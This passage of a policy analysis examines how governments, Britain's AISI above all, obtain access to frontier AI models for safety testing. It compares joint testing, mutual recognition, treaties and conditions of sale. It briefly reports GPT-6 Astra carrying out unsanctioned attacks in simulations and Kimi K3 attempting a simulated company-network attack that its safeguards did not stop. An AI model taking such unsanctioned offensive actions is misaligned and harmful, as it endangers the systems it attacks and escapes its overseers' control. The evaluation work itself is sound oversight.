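Sharing a model with AISI also adds little risk of theft if the weights stay on the developer's servers. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, the developers' security is a more urgent problem than British testers' access to the models.

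### What AISI could still test

AISI continued its work in the meantime, and on 28 September it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. In early September IBTimes UK reported that other companies were still giving AISI models before release, though the White House's request later put pre-release access to OpenAI's models in doubt. AISI could also buy access to models on general sale, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and download open-weight models.

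AISI could not use Mythos 5.1 even after its launch, because access was limited to American organisations. In June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were the same model with different safeguards. If that was also true of the 5.1 versions, AISI could have learned something about Mythos 5.1 by testing Fable 5.1, but Fable's safeguards would have blocked many of the requests that evaluators most needed to try.

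AISI might not have been able to run its full set of hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 in September anyway, because of the pause that followed its August incident.

### The international network

The ten members of the network of government institutes have worked together since November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the network's work more accurately, since its members mostly study how to test models.

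Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests. In the first, held in November 2024, they tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on two software platforms. The network recorded settings such as limits on answer length so that members could compare how their methods affected the results. Without these records, two institutes can get different scores for the same model and wrongly conclude that one of them is careless.

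The International Network of AI Safety Institutes introduced the second test at a summit in Paris, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the test, which covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the software that graded their answers both varied between languages. A country whose citizens mostly speak Malay therefore cannot assume that good results in English also hold in Malay.

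The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the test's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants concentrated on methodological problems, because testing agents was still new, and did not try to rank the models.

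These exercises make national results easier to compare, but the network cannot demand a model, approve one or require members to share their access. The published participant lists for the second and third tests do not include the United States, where most of the leading closed models come from. The US and Britain were both members in September 2026, and Britain was the coordinator, but this did not keep AISI's access open.

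### Other countries' approaches

Japan and Singapore have no leading AI developer, but they have used joint tests to gain influence over testing methods. AISI reports that Singapore's institute has also written guidance on testing a whole system rather than just the model inside it. This guidance suits a country that mainly deploys models, since a hospital's chatbot, for example, may fail because of the records it can open or the instructions its programmers gave it. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and has no fines.

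The openness about methods that Canada's institute recommends would most help countries that cannot test every model, since they depend on other people's reports.

India and China remain outside the network. India held an international AI summit in February 2026, but in its November 2025 governance guidelines it favored existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI act. Its hundreds of millions of potential users give it more bargaining power than most other countries without leading developers.

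China is in a different position because its companies train some of the strongest open-weight models. Since 2023, it has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register many chatbots offered to the public there. This lets Chinese officials see models before the public does, but the system also checks for political content, so other countries could not simply rely on its results.

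Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an "honest broker" in technical work because neither AI superpower created it. The idea is promising for research on how countries could check each other's claims about AI. But AISI's closest testing partner is an American institute, and the two have published joint findings on a Chinese model, so Chinese companies may not see AISI as neutral.

### How regulators rely on each other's tests

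Medicines regulation offers a useful example for countries that cannot repeat every test. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has been able to base its decision on an approval from a trusted foreign regulator, such as those of the United States, Japan or Singapore. The company supplies the foreign regulator's assessment, and the British regulator aims to decide within 60 days for the simplest recent cases and 110 days for others. This saves Britain most of the work, and its regulator can still refuse approval.

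Trust of this kind takes time to build. The US and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 that was supposed to let them accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. They had to renegotiate it and check each other's inspectors, and they didn't fully recognize each other's inspections for human medicines until 2019. The agreement still covers only inspections, and each side approves medicines itself.

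The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying too much on another country. European regulators originally accepted much of the FAA's work on the aircraft, including the FAA's mistakes. After the second crash, they grounded it on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. They then carried out their own review and test flights, and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA. An importing country needs the right to investigate and disagree, and enough experts to do so.

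If Canada wanted to rely on an American test of a new model, it would need the full report, including the model version, the terms of access and the token budget. Canada's institute would check whether the tests covered the dangers it cared about, repeat a few of them on the same model version and add tests of its own, such as French-language attacks on the safeguards. Canadian officials would then decide for themselves whether hospitals should use the model.

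The American testing center is not yet a suitable partner for this, because it has no legal duty to test every leading model and the White House can influence what it publishes. A country could rely on AISI's reports more easily, but only for models that AISI can test.

Recognition could still save a great deal of work. A full test takes six people three weeks, or 18 person-weeks. If all ten network members separately tested 40 models a year, they would need 160 testers. If one member fully tested each model and the other nine each spent two person-weeks on checks, they would need 32, or about three per member if they shared the lead role evenly. Three people cannot be experts in hacking, biology and the behaviour of agents, so each country would probably need a few more, but each country could specialise in one of these areas.

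### Options for a country without leading developers

A treaty is the only option that could bind the US government as well as American companies. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes included sharing access to models, according to the AI Security Institute, but it did not prevent the request in September. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further by letting a member demand a short-notice inspection in another member's territory, though the inspected country may shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. No member has ever used this right, partly because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation. Routine access before each release would cause less offence.

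An AI treaty could protect the secrets of the country that developed the model in a similar way, by keeping the weights on the developer's servers and admitting only testers with security clearance. Getting a treaty would be harder, because the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority and the Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. A written agreement between two governments, with fixed days for each institute's tests, is more realistic but easier to abandon.

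A country can make access to a model for testing a condition of selling it there, without any foreign government's consent. The EU's powers over models on its market show that a large buyer can do this, but a small one has much less leverage. If a country provides 1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $30 billion a year, the developer risks only $300 million a year by staying out, and may prefer to launch there late. If a group of countries provides 20%, the developer risks $6 billion. The group could accept one test by any qualified member, so that the developer would not face a dozen separate inspections.

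Conditions of sale have two weaknesses. They do not apply to a model that the developer does not offer in the country, as was the case with Mythos 5.1 in Britain. They can also conflict with another government's orders. If the US government forbids a company to share a model and the British government demands access, the company will probably withdraw from the smaller market, as Anthropic's cut-off of foreign users in June suggests.

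Joint testing is less confrontational, because the host government sees what the visitors see. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment in late 2024. In July 2026 they tested China's Kimi K3 together and published their results a week after its launch, before the date set for releasing its weights. In 41 tasks on attacking the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. But UK AISI and CAISI report that it completed a full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. The host government in a joint test can also impose limits or end the cooperation.

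Any country can test a model after its release, and the country where it was developed has little reason to object. Such testing is especially useful for open-weight models, which a testing body can download and run for as long as it likes. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Early tests of closed models can therefore give a government several months, though fewer than before, to prepare for abilities that will later be available in models anyone can download.

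Outsiders find a developer's claims harder to check when the model is closed. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, found that some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that customers could not use.

| Option | Main obstacle | Security concern for the developing country | Would it have covered Mythos 5.1 in Britain? |
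|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty right of access | The US or China has to agree | Foreign testers may learn of flaws in its own systems first | Yes, if it included limited releases |
| Recognition of another country's tests | The other country must test well and share its reports | Low, if it can remove details of attacks | Only if the US shared its report |
| Access as a condition of sale | The developer can leave a small market | High, because its government has not agreed to the access | No, because the model was not on sale there |
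| Joint testing | The host can limit or end it | Low, because its own staff take part | Only if the US invited AISI |
| Testing after release | The model may already be causing harm | Very low | No, because only American organisations could use it |

A country with no experience of testing models should begin by testing released ones on its own languages and essential services, because it can do so without permission. The skills it builds would make it a more useful partner in joint tests and let it judge other countries' reports instead of accepting them on trust. It and its neighbours could then make access for testing a condition of sale, while offering to accept a test by any member of the group.

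Britain has more to offer in return because AISI finds flaws that American developers then fix. A written agreement with the US government could build on this by guaranteeing that AISI can test models in parallel with US agencies, which would get a short head start. The agreement should cover limited releases such as Mythos 5.1 and require the US to give reasons and an end date whenever it asks a developer to hold a model back.
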